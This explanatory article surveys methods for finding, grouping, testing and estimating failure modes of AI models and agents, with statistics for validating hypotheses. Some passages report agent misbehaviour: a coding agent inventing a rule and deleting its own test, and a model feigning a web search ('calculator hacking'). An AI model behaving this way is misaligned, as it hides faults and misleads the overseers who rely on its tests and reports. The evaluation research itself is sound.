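Suppose the similarities are 0.66 for A and B, 0.60 for B and C, and 0.70 for C and D. The other three pairs score 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, so the group's average is 0.41. If a failure outside the group has a similarity of 0.45 to one member, the difference is −0.04 and the group fails the check. ProbeAgent then removes the weakest link, between B and C, which splits the group in two. A and B have a similarity of 0.66, and their closest outsider is C at 0.60, so they pass with a difference of 0.06. C and D pass too. With a margin of 0.10, ProbeAgent would have separated A and B as well.

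This check made a large difference in an experiment on 961 failures. The full method, with a margin of 0.05, formed 505 groups. Without the check, it formed only 23, one of which contained 650 of the failures. Removing the check also lowered a measure of how well the descriptions fitted new failures from 91.8% to 78.0%, and from 91.4% to 70.7% when the team repeated the evaluation.

To calculate this measure, ProbeAgent sets aside every fourth failure before it forms the groups. A language model later reads each of these failures and the finished descriptions, then picks the description that fits or answers that none does. The pair judge then compares the failure with the first member of the chosen group. The score is the share of choices that the judge confirms.

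This is a lenient test. Failures that match no description don't count, so a system could score 100% even if its descriptions covered only a tenth of the new failures. The same model, GPT-5.6-sol, also explains the failures, writes the descriptions, assigns the new failures to them and confirms its own assignments. The drop to 78.0% is still informative because both versions of the method had the same advantages.

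The same experiment does not support using a model to judge uncertain pairs. When the team replaced the two cut-offs with a single one, calls to the judge fell from 7,449 to zero and the score was 92.1%, slightly higher than the full method's. A developer could probably leave out the pair judgments and keep the check on whole groups.

### ProbeAgent's descriptions

After forming the groups, GPT-5.6-sol describes each one. The description must fit every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. In the main run of 1,244 failures, 536 of the 565 groups received a description that met this standard.

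ProbeAgent compares failures with other failures, while ProbeLLM compares them with successes. ProbeAgent's descriptions should therefore distinguish errors better, for example by separating an agent that never saves its file from one that tries to save it but gets a write error. But the descriptions give less information about when the agent would have succeeded.

Two people checked descriptions for 30 failures that the system had set aside and later assigned to a group. For each failure, they judged the assigned description and one from a similar group, without knowing which was which. One person accepted 28 of the assigned descriptions and the other accepted 26, an average of 90.0%. Each rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives, or 83.3%. With only 30 failures, the true rates could plausibly be from about 74% to 97% for acceptance and 66% to 93% for rejection. The sample also left out failures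 that matched no description.

The 536 descriptions overstate the number of failure modes, because 361 of the 565 groups contain only one failure. A failure mode has to recur, and a single case can't show that it does. Only 27 groups contain failures from more than one agent configuration (a model and the software that runs it).

The number of groups also kept growing as the researchers added failures. With the same margin of 0.05, 961 failures gave 505 groups and 1,244 failures gave 659, or about 1.9 failures per group both times. If the list of groups had been nearly complete, most of the extra failures would have fit into existing groups. The list also mainly covers a few tasks, since five of the starting tasks accounted for about 94% of the groups in a breakdown of 16 configurations.

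There is some evidence that the groups reflect real habits of the agents. Four of the nine pairs of configurations that differed only in model version or software shared at least one group, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs. But the nine pairs also started from the same four tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

### Fixed lists of failure types

Developers can also assign each failure to an entry in a fixed list. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a well-known list called MAST, derived from transcripts of teams of AI agents at work. MAST groups 14 failure modes, such as repeating a step or stopping too early, into three broad categories. A fixed list makes it easy to compare two systems or track one over time. But one entry can cover different kinds of failure. For example, "stopping too early" could include both an agent that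 forgets to save its report and one that gives up after a failed download.

Huang and colleagues measured this loss of detail with a list of eight categories. The largest category, "incomplete", contained 264 of 961 failures, which ProbeAgent had spread over 163 groups. In one group, agents planned a necessary action but never carried it out. In another, agents kept doing research until the run ended and never created the required file. These two errors need different training examples, but both are labeled "incomplete".

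However, 163 groups for 264 failures is too many for most purposes, because a developer can't plan 163 repairs. The median ProbeAgent group had one failure, while the median category in the fixed list had 94, and a category like "incomplete" is too broad to plan a repair around. The margin μ changes how finely ProbeAgent divides the failures, but the agreement score is little help in choosing it. On the 1,244 failures, raising μ from 0.02 to 0.05 increased the number of groups from 565 to 659 but raised the score only from 88.5% to 89.3%.

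A fixed list can be more detailed and record causes too. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sorts the failures of AI research agents into 45 patterns, such as confirmation bias and made-up results. It classifies each pattern by the research stage where it appears and by one of four root causes, such as poor grounding in the evidence. This lets a developer see whether failures at different stages have the same kind of cause. But someone still has to add an entry when agents fail in a new way.

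NVIDIA's AutoFA combines the two approaches. According to Barlark, it starts with a fixed list of failure categories from Scale AI. On BabyVision, a visual benchmark, 89% of failures fell into one category, "observation failure", which means only that the model misread the picture. AutoFA therefore has a coding agent read the transcripts, guess at recurring mechanisms and write a Python program to detect each one. This added 13 categories to the list.

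One of the mechanisms is an inability to answer "none". In a question from CharXiv, the chart benchmark, the model had to pick the line that stayed above the others. It identified that the lines crossed, so no line qualified. It then inferred that such questions usually expect a line, and named one. This mechanism accounted for 21% of failures on CharXiv and 26% on BabyVision. Training on more pictures would do little to fix it, because the model had read the chart correctly.

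AutoFA found that agents sometimes failed coding tasks because they invented rules. One agent decided that a program for changing a character in a string must not accept negative positions, then deleted its own test of negative positions. Invented rules were the first or second most common cause of failure for three models, accounting for 9 of 35 failures for GLM-5.3, 10 of 47 for Kimi K3 and 10 of 48 for Qwen 3.8.

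Because a detector is a program, developers can read its definition and rerun it after retraining, but it may still detect the wrong thing. Barlark reports that AutoFA's claims matched the model's behaviour in 78% to 90% of the cases reviewed, compared with 60% to 69% for a baseline method. When NVIDIA pooled all four visual benchmarks, the two methods tied at 75%. AutoFA's advantage may therefore depend on analysing one benchmark at a time.

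### How often people describe a group correctly

In a study of an object detector, Johnson and colleagues found that people also struggle to describe groups of failures. They selected 60 groups of photographs, each showing one type of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Twenty groups came from Domino, 20 came from PlaneSpot, and 20 were a baseline of randomly chosen photographs in which the detector had missed the object.

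Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of up to 20 photographs, and did not know how the researchers had chosen them. For each group, they described where they thought the model was failing and marked the photographs that fitted their description. Each group went to three students, which gave 180 descriptions.

The researchers could test the 136 descriptions for which they found at least 15 other matching photographs. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than usual for the object.

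| How the photographs were chosen | Correct descriptions | Average number of photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was small enough that it could be due to chance. The two algorithms did equally well on the number of photographs that fitted the description, although their shares of correct descriptions differed by 24 percentage points. The students could therefore tell almost nothing about whether a description was correct from how well it fitted. Across both algorithms, 61% of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 photographs.

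This can happen because the algorithms use the model's errors to form the groups, so a group may leave out photographs that fit its description but that the model got right.

The students often disagreed as well. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups that Domino and PlaneSpot had chosen, and each gave a different one for 30%. If a team asks only one person to describe each group, its conclusion could easily depend on whom it asks.

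These results limit what the human checks of ProbeLLM and ProbeAgent can establish. ProbeLLM's annotators compared each description with several failures from its cluster, while ProbeAgent's compared it with a single failure. In both checks, annotators judged only whether a description fits failures that have already happened, much like the measure that failed to predict correctness in the photograph study. A description such as "stops before saving the file" can still accurately describe what went wrong in those runs. But any claim about when the failure happens, such as "when the task requires a JSON file", remains in doubt, because checking it requires runs in which the agent might have succeeded.

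### Whether people should read the failures first

Some specialists think developers automate this work too early. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, advise people who know the product to read transcripts and write notes in their own words before anyone defines categories. A language model can help sort the notes afterwards. The software company Langfuse gives similar advice in *Error analysis*, which traces the method to qualitative research. Langfuse adds that failures are usually specific to a product, such as a support bot missing a follow-up.

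One argument for this approach is that a model may lack information about what the product is supposed to do. For example, a reply can be accurate and polite but still break a company's refund policy. Another is that people change their standards as they read outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out their criteria. If a model writes the list of failure types before anyone has read the outputs, the list can't reflect what people would learn from reading them.

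The main argument for automation is scale. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Chatrath and Xue, 2026), which describes Scale AI's tool for analysing agent failures, points out that some failures are rare but dangerous, and hard to find in an agent's transcripts. A person who reads 100 randomly chosen failures has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a type that makes up 3% of all failures, but only a 26% chance if the type makes up 0.3%. A system that reads 5,000 failures would find about 15 examples of the rarer type, which might be enough to form a group.

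Another argument for automation is that models often agree with people. In the study by Hu and colleagues, people and models judged whether the agent or the task had caused a failure. The best model agreed with the human labels almost as well as people agreed with one another. Human annotators also accepted most of ProbeAgent's descriptions. These results suggest that models can apply a definition someone has already written and describe failures in a way that people accept.

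Neither result shows whether a model leaves out whole categories. To test that, people would have to read a random sample of failures and list the categories themselves before checking how many the model had found. The test of GH-ESD came close, because researchers had defined the weaknesses themselves, but familiar ones may have been over-represented.

A person with limited time might start with the failures that the system could not group. In ProbeLLM's results, these make up between a third and a half of the total. They have no description, so developers who read only the descriptions will miss them.

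## Testing a proposed explanation and estimating how often the failure occurs

A description that fits a set of past failures is only a hypothesis, because other descriptions usually fit the same failures. For example, the target model that counted 10 fence posts instead of 11 and 18 pages instead of 19 may go wrong whenever both ends of a range should be counted. It may instead be misreading the phrase "including both", which appears in both questions. These explanations call for different training examples.

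A tester can separate competing explanations with two kinds of new question. The first kind keeps the suspected trigger and changes everything else, for example by asking how many days a festival lasts if it opens on 3 June and closes on 9 June. If the target answers six instead of seven, the error does not depend on fences, books or the phrase "including both". The second kind removes the trigger and keeps everything else, by asking about the same fence with a post at only one end. If the target gets that wrong too, something other than the range is causing the error. A thorough test uses both kinds, because a target that fails every question with the trigger might also fail without it.

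### Sibling tasks

ProbeAgent creates new tasks, called *sibling tasks*, that keep the trigger but can differ from the original in subject, data, tools, names or output format. They must pass the same admission test as other tasks. The same agent then attempts each one, normally three times, and a language model judges whether the error recurred.

A sibling reproduces the error if the error occurs in at least one run. With m for the number of siblings tested and ρ for the number that reproduce the error, Huang and colleagues assign one of four verdicts:

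| Verdict | Condition | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | m ≥ 3 and ρ/m ≥ 2/3 | 20 |
| Weak | m ≥ 3 and 0 < ρ/m < 2/3 | 26 |
| Task-specific | m ≥ 3 and ρ = 0 | 48 |
| Unverified | m < 3 | 25 |

ProbeAgent tested 119 of its 239 proposed explanations within its budget. Of the 94 with enough siblings, about half never recurred, and about a fifth met the criterion for agent behaviour.

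These verdicts depend heavily on how often the agent makes the error. If it does so in a share p of runs, the chance that one sibling reproduces the error is r = 1 − (1 − p)³, and the chance that at least two of three siblings do is 3r²(1 − r) + r³. This gives:

| Share of runs with the error | Agent behaviour | Weak | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 31% | 63% |
| 10% | 18% | 43% | 39% |
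| 30% | 73% | 23% | 4% |

The rule works well for common errors but can mislabel rarer ones as task-specific. An agent that forgets to save its work in one run out of ten, whatever the task, has a serious weakness, but the rule would label it task-specific 39% of the time. With ten runs per sibling instead of three, the rule would classify the same error as agent behaviour 72% of the time.

More runs also make it more likely that a sibling is counted by mistake, because one wrong verdict from the judge is enough. If the judge wrongly reported the error in 5% of runs, then with three runs per sibling, an error that never recurred would not be classified as task-specific 37% of the time.

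The results suggest real differences between the explanations. If every error had recurred in about 7% of runs, the rate that matches the 48 of 94 errors that never recurred, there would have been about 36 weak verdicts and 10 verdicts of agent behaviour. The actual counts were 26 and 20, so some errors probably recurred often and many hardly at all.

Sibling tests keep the trigger in place, so they show that an agent repeats an error but not what causes it. Suppose the explanation is that an agent never saves its result "when the task requires a JSON file". If the agent in fact never saves any kind of file, it would repeat the error on the sibling tasks and the explanation would wrongly pass the test. Matched tasks that require other formats would expose the mistake. In addition, 404 of ProbeAgent's 565 failure groups have no linked sibling test, and only 33 have the agent behaviour verdict.

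### Generating and editing images

A tester can remove a suspected trigger from an image and leave most of the image unchanged. MAIA, an agent that Rott Shaham and colleagues presented in 2024, ran experiments of this kind. It proposed a feature that a vision model might rely on, generated or edited images to test the idea, and used the model's scores to revise its hypothesis until it reached a conclusion.

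The self-reflective agent by Li and colleagues, which investigated the teddy bear detector, works in much the same way but then checks its conclusion on new images:

1. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes two sets of image descriptions. Both sets include the object, but only one includes the suspected feature. Other details vary within each set.
2. An image generator produces the pictures, and the target scores them.
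3. If the average scores of the two sets are far enough apart, the agent accepts the conclusion. If not, it studies the pictures that broke the prediction and starts another round of experiments.

After ten rounds without success, the agent returns the conclusion that matched the target's scores best.

The test needs the set without the feature. An ordinary teddy bear detector would give high scores to bears in classrooms because they are bears, and we could tell that the classroom makes no difference only by also scoring bears elsewhere.

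Newly generated pictures can still mislead, because a generator asked for a classroom may add children. This matters for the teddy bear detector, which responded to a child interacting with the bear rather than to the classroom. Editing the child out of a picture is a cleaner test, though the edit may leave traces that affect the score. A tester can check for this by making a similar edit to an irrelevant part of the picture.

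Li and colleagues acknowledge that poor generated images limit the method for rare concepts, and that the agent's prior beliefs may lead to confirmation bias. The agent also tends to stop after finding one cause. They built five models in which either of two features was enough for a high score, and the agent found both features in only one of the models.

Some triggers vary in strength, so a tester can also check, as GH-ESD does, whether errors become more common as the trigger gets stronger. Zhang and colleagues fitted a line and also tried a version based on Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently one quantity rises with another. This version accepts a hypothesis if the correlation is at least 0.5 and statistically significant at the 5% level. That level suits a single test, but a system that checks hundreds of hypotheses will accept some by chance.

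### Weak groups that appear by chance

Suppose a target model makes errors on 10% of all inputs, and a tool divides the test set into 100 slices of 20 items each, none with a true error rate above 10%. An average slice contains two errors. The chance that a slice contains five or more is 4.3%, so about four of the slices will show an error rate of at least 25% by chance. A language model asked to explain those four could probably produce a plausible description of each.

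This is selection error: the same data both pick out a slice and measure how bad it is. The problem grows quickly with the number of tests. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in m independent tests at significance level α as

1 − (1 − α)^m.

At the 5% level, this comes to 64% for 20 tests and over 99% for 100.

The simplest remedy is to retest the slices on fresh data. In 20 new items, each of the four slices flagged by chance again has a 4.3% chance of five or more errors, so on average only about 0.2 of them would pass. Retesting also loses some real findings. A slice with a true error rate of 30% has a 76% chance of showing five or more errors in one sample, but only a 58% chance of doing so in both.

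Data that have influenced a hypothesis no longer count as fresh for testing it. If a developer rewords a description after it fails the check and retests it on the same items, the new version may pass by luck. Likewise, when the self-reflective agent returns the best of ten conclusions, the winning score is probably too high, and a fair score requires another set of images.

A second remedy is to demand stronger evidence when there are more tests. Each slice gets a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the slice were harmless. Under the Bonferroni correction, a slice passes only if its p-value is at most α/m, where m is the number of tests. With 100 slices and α at 5%, the limit is 0.0005, so a slice needs at least eight errors in 20 items to pass. A slice with a true error rate of 30% would have that many errors only 23% of the time.

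The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) · q,

and reports the first k slices. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false findings among those reported at or below q. If ten of 100 slices have p-values of 0.01 or less, the method reports all ten with q at 10%. Chance alone would put about one harmless slice in 100 below 0.01, so about one of the ten is probably false.

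Both methods require the number of tests, m, in advance, but an agent that invents hypotheses as it goes does not have a fixed number. Chung and colleagues therefore use alpha-investing in Slice Finder. The tool starts with a budget of error probability, uses part of it on each test, and regains some whenever a slice tests as significant.

An agent may also check the evidence after every probe and stop when it has enough. With ordinary p-values, this can produce false findings because the agent may stop when the results look significant by chance. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes POPPER, an agent that avoids this problem with e-values. An e-value is a score whose average is at most 1 when there is no real effect, whatever the earlier results were. POPPER combines these scores and accepts the hypothesis once the combined score reaches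 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate.

For example, to compare a 30% failure rate with the usual 10%, a tester could start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 0.3/0.1 = 3 after each failure and by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 after each correct answer. If the slice's failure rate were the usual 10%, the score would have at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the test went on. The tester could therefore stop once the score reached 20. Three failures and one correct answer give a score of 21, so four probes could be enough.

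Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tried several of these checks on a language model. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 160 questions that required it to find a code in linked tables, and compared error rates for ten properties of the questions. To see what luck could produce, they shuffled the yes-or-no labels for each property across the questions. These "decoys" keep the group sizes but have no real link to the errors. For a given cut-off τ, the estimated share of false findings is

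(L / K) · D(τ) / max(1, R(τ)),

where R(τ) counts how many of the L real properties have an error gap of at least τ, and D(τ) counts how many of the K decoys do. The researchers used the smallest cut-off that kept this share at or below 10%. They then required a gap of at least ten percentage points in the same direction on held-out questions.

Six properties passed. The model failed 65% of questions that needed three table lookups to get from a project to its code, compared with 7.5% of those that needed one. The gap was 67 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 48 on the held-out ones. Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six properties, so the decoys offered no advantage here. In simulations with no real patterns, the decoys led to a confirmed false finding in up to 8.5% of audits, compared with at most 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

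None of the properties tested on two public benchmarks passed, although SliceLine found groups with high error rates in both. The model may still have weaknesses there, because in simulations with the same sample sizes, the decoy method confirmed a real 15-point gap less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be at least 36 points for the method to confirm it about 80% of the time.

An agent that can write its own questions can test a suspected slice with 200 new ones instead of 20. If the true error rate were 10%, 200 questions would almost never produce 50 errors by chance.

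Developers should also report how uncertain an error rate is. The Wilson interval, a common choice, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In a comparison of agents on the same tasks, Huang and colleagues found that Kimi K3 failed 4 of 18 trials, which gives an interval from 9% to 45%. Even this may be too narrow because the 18 trials came from only five environments, and runs in the same environment tend to have similar results.

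An interval does not correct for selection. For a slice with five errors in 20 items, the interval runs from 11% to 47%, so all four lucky slices in the example would have intervals that exclude their true rate of 10%.

### Estimating the natural failure rate

A confirmed weakness may still be too rare in ordinary use to deserve a repair, and the error rate from a targeted search cannot show this. To estimate the natural failure rate, a developer has to weight each group of inputs by how often it occurs in use:

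natural failure rate = Σₖ wₖ · fₖ

Here wₖ is the share of ordinary inputs in group k, and fₖ is the target's failure rate on that group. The target described earlier fails half of all questions about leap years and 1% of the rest. If 0.2% of users' questions are about leap years, its natural failure rate is 0.002 × 0.5 + 0.998 × 0.01, or about 1.1%. Its failure rate was about 40% in the search in which 80 of the 100 questions were about leap years.

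A tester can apply the same correction to individual probes, which statisticians call importance sampling. With p(x) for the probability of a probe in ordinary use and q(x) for its probability in the search,

natural failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

In the example, a leap-year failure has a weight of 0.002/0.8 = 0.0025, and any other failure has a weight of 0.998/0.2 = 4.99. The 40 or so leap-year failures add only 0.1 of a percentage point to the estimate, and the rest depends on 20 questions. If the target answers all 20 correctly, which happens 82% of the time, the estimate is 0.1%. If it fails one, the estimate is 5.1%. The method is right on average, but this search is a poor basis for an estimate because it included few of the questions that people usually ask.

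Weighting can't help if the search could never produce certain ordinary inputs, because q(x) is zero for them and their failures are missing from the data. In other cases the weights can't be calculated. p(x) may be unknown for a new product, and q(x) is usually unknown for an agent that changes its strategy after every answer. The developer can weight broad groups of inputs instead, but this assumes that the agent's leap-year questions are as hard as those of real users, and an agent that looks for failures will tend to write harder ones.

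It is usually safer to start with a random sample of ordinary inputs from usage logs. A developer can pick out the inputs that match the description of the weakness and run the target on them. This estimates both the share of inputs that match and the failure rate on them. But 10,000 logged questions would contain only about 20 on leap years, and if the target failed ten of those, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from 30% to 70%.

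Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used ordinary conversations to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team later applied the same graders to the released model. OpenAI has started using the method in its safety reviews, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

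The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with only 7 of 13 for prompts that had previously made models misbehave. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same.

Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the software that served real users, not to changes in what users asked.

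### Failures too rare for ordinary sampling

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If n independent trials produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations in future and correcting for the resulting bias.

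Some researchers already do this for a model's replies to a single prompt. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) draws replies from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights each reply by p(y)/q(y), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. In the earlier goblin example, reweighting raised the chance of the word "goblins" from 2% to about 10%. Weighting each appearance by about 0.2 brings the estimate back to 2%.

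BLOOM-WILT could not recover every natural rate this way, because its probability floor excludes some replies and a weighted estimate would miss any failures among them.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they don't need an altered one. They use the model's internal representations to judge which unfinished replies are more likely to end in the failure, and regularly shift effort towards those replies.

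A failure rate for one prompt may not hold for another. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates failure rates across many prompts. Its system, RARETRAP, turns random numbers into prompts, keeps those with the worst results, and generates similar prompts whose results are at least as bad. It repeats this until enough prompts reach the chosen level of severity. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the prompts reach that level after three stages, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

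RARETRAP estimated how often models give very long and repetitive replies, using as few as 200 prompts. Developers can use it to compare models because every model faces the same distribution of prompts. But the distribution is artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often users would see the failure.

### Estimating what the search has missed

Even after a long search, a developer needs to know how much remains to be found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species. If many of the species in a sample appear only once, there are probably others that the sample missed. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation belongs to a new species as

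f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of observations.

In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied this to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He treated the paths that an input could take through the program's code as the species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing library, 447 paths had occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, it was less than 1 in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no input has yet caused a crash, the estimated chance of finding a new path is an upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause one.

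Another formula, called Chao1, estimates the total number of species from S, the number found so far, and f₂, the number seen exactly twice:

S + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁² / (2f₂)

The fuzzer had found 4,944 paths after 12 hours, 70 of them exactly twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week it had found 5,392 and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the early estimate was much too high. The estimates were too low for other programs.

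The same calculation applies to failure modes. In ProbeAgent's main run, 361 of the 1,244 failures were alone in their group. If the failures were independent draws, the next one would have about a 29% chance of belonging to a new group. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites an error bound for independent samples that puts this estimate within about 14 percentage points of the true value, with 95% confidence. But the estimate depends on how finely ProbeAgent divides the failures. With the stricter margin of 0.05, about three-quarters of the 659 groups contained a single failure, and the estimate rises to 40%.

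Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, face the same difficulty when they estimate how much of a model's future use will involve situations that its data cover poorly. They count a situation as poorly covered if it appears fewer than five times in the data. For both motion sensors and hospital records, they report that such situations make up about 95% of use. The hospital figure comes from only 275 admissions divided by detailed diagnosis codes, so broader categories would have given a lower figure. Both figures measure scarce data rather than errors, and a model may well do fine in a situation it has rarely seen.

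An adaptive search creates a more serious problem, because Good–Turing assumes that the chance of drawing each failure mode stays the same. If a search has found 100 failures, and 30 of them are the only examples of their modes, the estimate is 30%. If the search then tries variants of those 30 failures and finds two more in each mode, it has 160 failures and no mode that it has seen only once. The estimate drops to zero, although the search has not explored any new area. ProbeLLM's Micro tree and ProbeAgent's sibling tasks both produce repeats in this way, so the 29% for ProbeAgent may be too low.

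Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied this bias in fuzzers that learn from earlier results and developed estimators that correct for it. They found that the usual estimators substantially understated the remaining risk, so an engineer who relied on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early. For language models, a developer could choose some probes at random and apply Good–Turing to those alone. This would take many probes for a good model, since 1,000 random questions would yield only 50 failures at a 5% error rate, too few for the error bound to be useful.

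It would also help to know how the number of failure modes grows as a search continues. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that, within one area of use, the number of recurring modes grows only with the logarithm of the number of failures, so a fairly small catalogue would cover most failures. According to the paper, nobody has tested this by counting the modes in samples of increasing size. ProbeAgent's list of groups shows no such slowdown, even among recurring groups. With the margin at 0.05, adding 29% more failures raised the number of groups with at least two failures by 33%, from 124 to about 165. However, those failures came from many agents and many kinds of task, so growth might still slow for a single agent doing one kind of work.

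## Deciding what data to gather or generate

More training data is the obvious response to a confirmed weakness, but it cures only some weaknesses. Suppose a model often gives the wrong total for scanned receipts. If it saw few receipts in training, more of them should help. But if the annotators often typed the subtotal instead of the total, more receipts from the same annotators would teach the model the same mistake. If the scanner cuts off the bottom of the page, the total is missing from the image and the model can only guess. And if the model answers "12 dollars" where the scoring program accepts only "$12", the fault is in the program. A developer therefore needs to find the cause before ordering any data:

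| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Errors become rarer as the slice's training data grow | Gather or generate more |
| Wrong labels | Experts disagree with the labels | Correct the labels |
| Missing information | People cannot answer from the same input either | Change the input |
| Surrounding software | The same model succeeds with other settings | Fix the software |

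Hashmi and colleagues ran into the last cause twice while building VisionPsy-Nano, their model for phones. To make it faster, they tried software that divides a small image into 64 pieces for the model to process instead of 1,088. When they applied this setting to the finished model, its score on ChartQA, a test of chart reading, fell from 78.7 to 69.4. A developer who had tested only this set-up might have ordered thousands of training charts to fix a weakness that came from the image software. Training a separate version with the new setting from the start did help, and that version scored 77.4.

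Scoring caused a similar problem. Five of the team's benchmarks normally require an exact match, so "12 percent" counts as wrong if the reference answer is "12%". When a language model judged the answers instead, the original, untrained model's score on these five rose by an average of 6.7 points. More pictures would not have fixed those errors, because the model had read the pictures correctly.

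The team also compared its model with similar small models to decide which weaknesses to work on. If all of them did badly on a slice, the team blamed their size. If only its own model did badly, the team blamed the training data. A slice was a promising target if a competitor did well on it, since a model of that size could evidently learn the skill. This is an easy way to set priorities, but a weakness that all the models share may not come from their size. They may have trained on public data with the same gap, or the test's reference answers may be wrong.

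### Finding real examples and generating new ones

If a slice needs more data, a developer can look for real examples that match its description, but these are usually rare. If one road photograph in 5,000 shows a flood, a pool of a million unlabelled photographs contains 200. A classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other photographs would return 180 floods and about 10,000 false matches, so someone would have to check more than 50 photographs for each flood found. Cutting the false flags to 0.1% would reduce this to about seven. The classifier will also tend to find the most obvious floods, which the target model may already handle.

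Robots and cars record many of their failures, so their developers can start from those recordings when deciding what data to gather. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) sorted these recordings into groups and used the groups to target data collection. They applied the method to robots in kitchens, robots navigating offices, and dashcam videos of car crashes.

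The system first shortens each recording. It starts at the moment of failure and works outward in both directions, keeping a frame only if it differs enough from the last one it kept. Gemini 2.5 Pro then explains the failure, and a second language model groups the explanations. Because the groups depend on how the request is worded, the second model repeats the grouping under different wordings and merges the results. It then assigns each recording to a group or marks it as an outlier. The size of a group shows how often that kind of failure occurs in the logs.

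For the kitchen robots, the groups included failed grasps and drops, wrong choices of tool or container, and misidentified objects. These failures require different data. More demonstrations of carrying pots might help a robot that drops them, but not one whose planner picks the wrong pot.

The explanations are the weak point. A language model judged that they agreed with the experts' explanations for 76% of failures in simulation but only 57% of those on real robots. Sampling frames at a fixed rate did worse, with agreement of at most 69% in simulation and 43% on real robots. If four in ten explanations are wrong, some new recordings will address the wrong problem, so a person should watch a few failures from each group before anyone records more.

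The other option is to generate examples. A generator can produce a thousand images of flooded roads in an afternoon, but the images may look unrealistic, have the wrong labels or be too similar to each other.

Liu and colleagues tested how useful different kinds of generated data were. They used AuditDM, which trains one model to find another's weaknesses, to produce extra training data for PaliGemma2-3B:

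| Extra training data | Everyday scenes (GQA) | Locating objects (RefCOCO) | Diagrams (AI2D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| New questions about real images | 68.5 | Worse | 78.2 |
| Edited images | 67.2 | 74.6 | 76.3 |
| Newly generated images | 66.9 | Worse | Worse |

New questions about real images worked best for scenes and diagrams. Completely new images helped least, and the model did worse on diagrams as more of them were added, probably because the image generator draws poor diagrams. Locating objects was hard to improve because each example needs the object's exact position, which is difficult to label automatically. An edited image could keep its original label only if the edit did not move the object.

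Generating images also takes a lot of compute. For a larger experiment with Gemma3-4B, the team spent 63 hours generating them on 16 H100 chips, and another 29 hours training the auditor.

Lack of variety is easy to miss because each example can look fine by itself. *Know What You Don't Know* (Yang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoSyn, a system that generates practice tasks for AI agents. When one model chose the topics and planned the tasks for an airline's service agent, 93.6% of the accepted tasks were about changing flights, and two of the six kinds of request never appeared. When a separate model chose the topics, all six kinds appeared, and the most common made up 23.4%.

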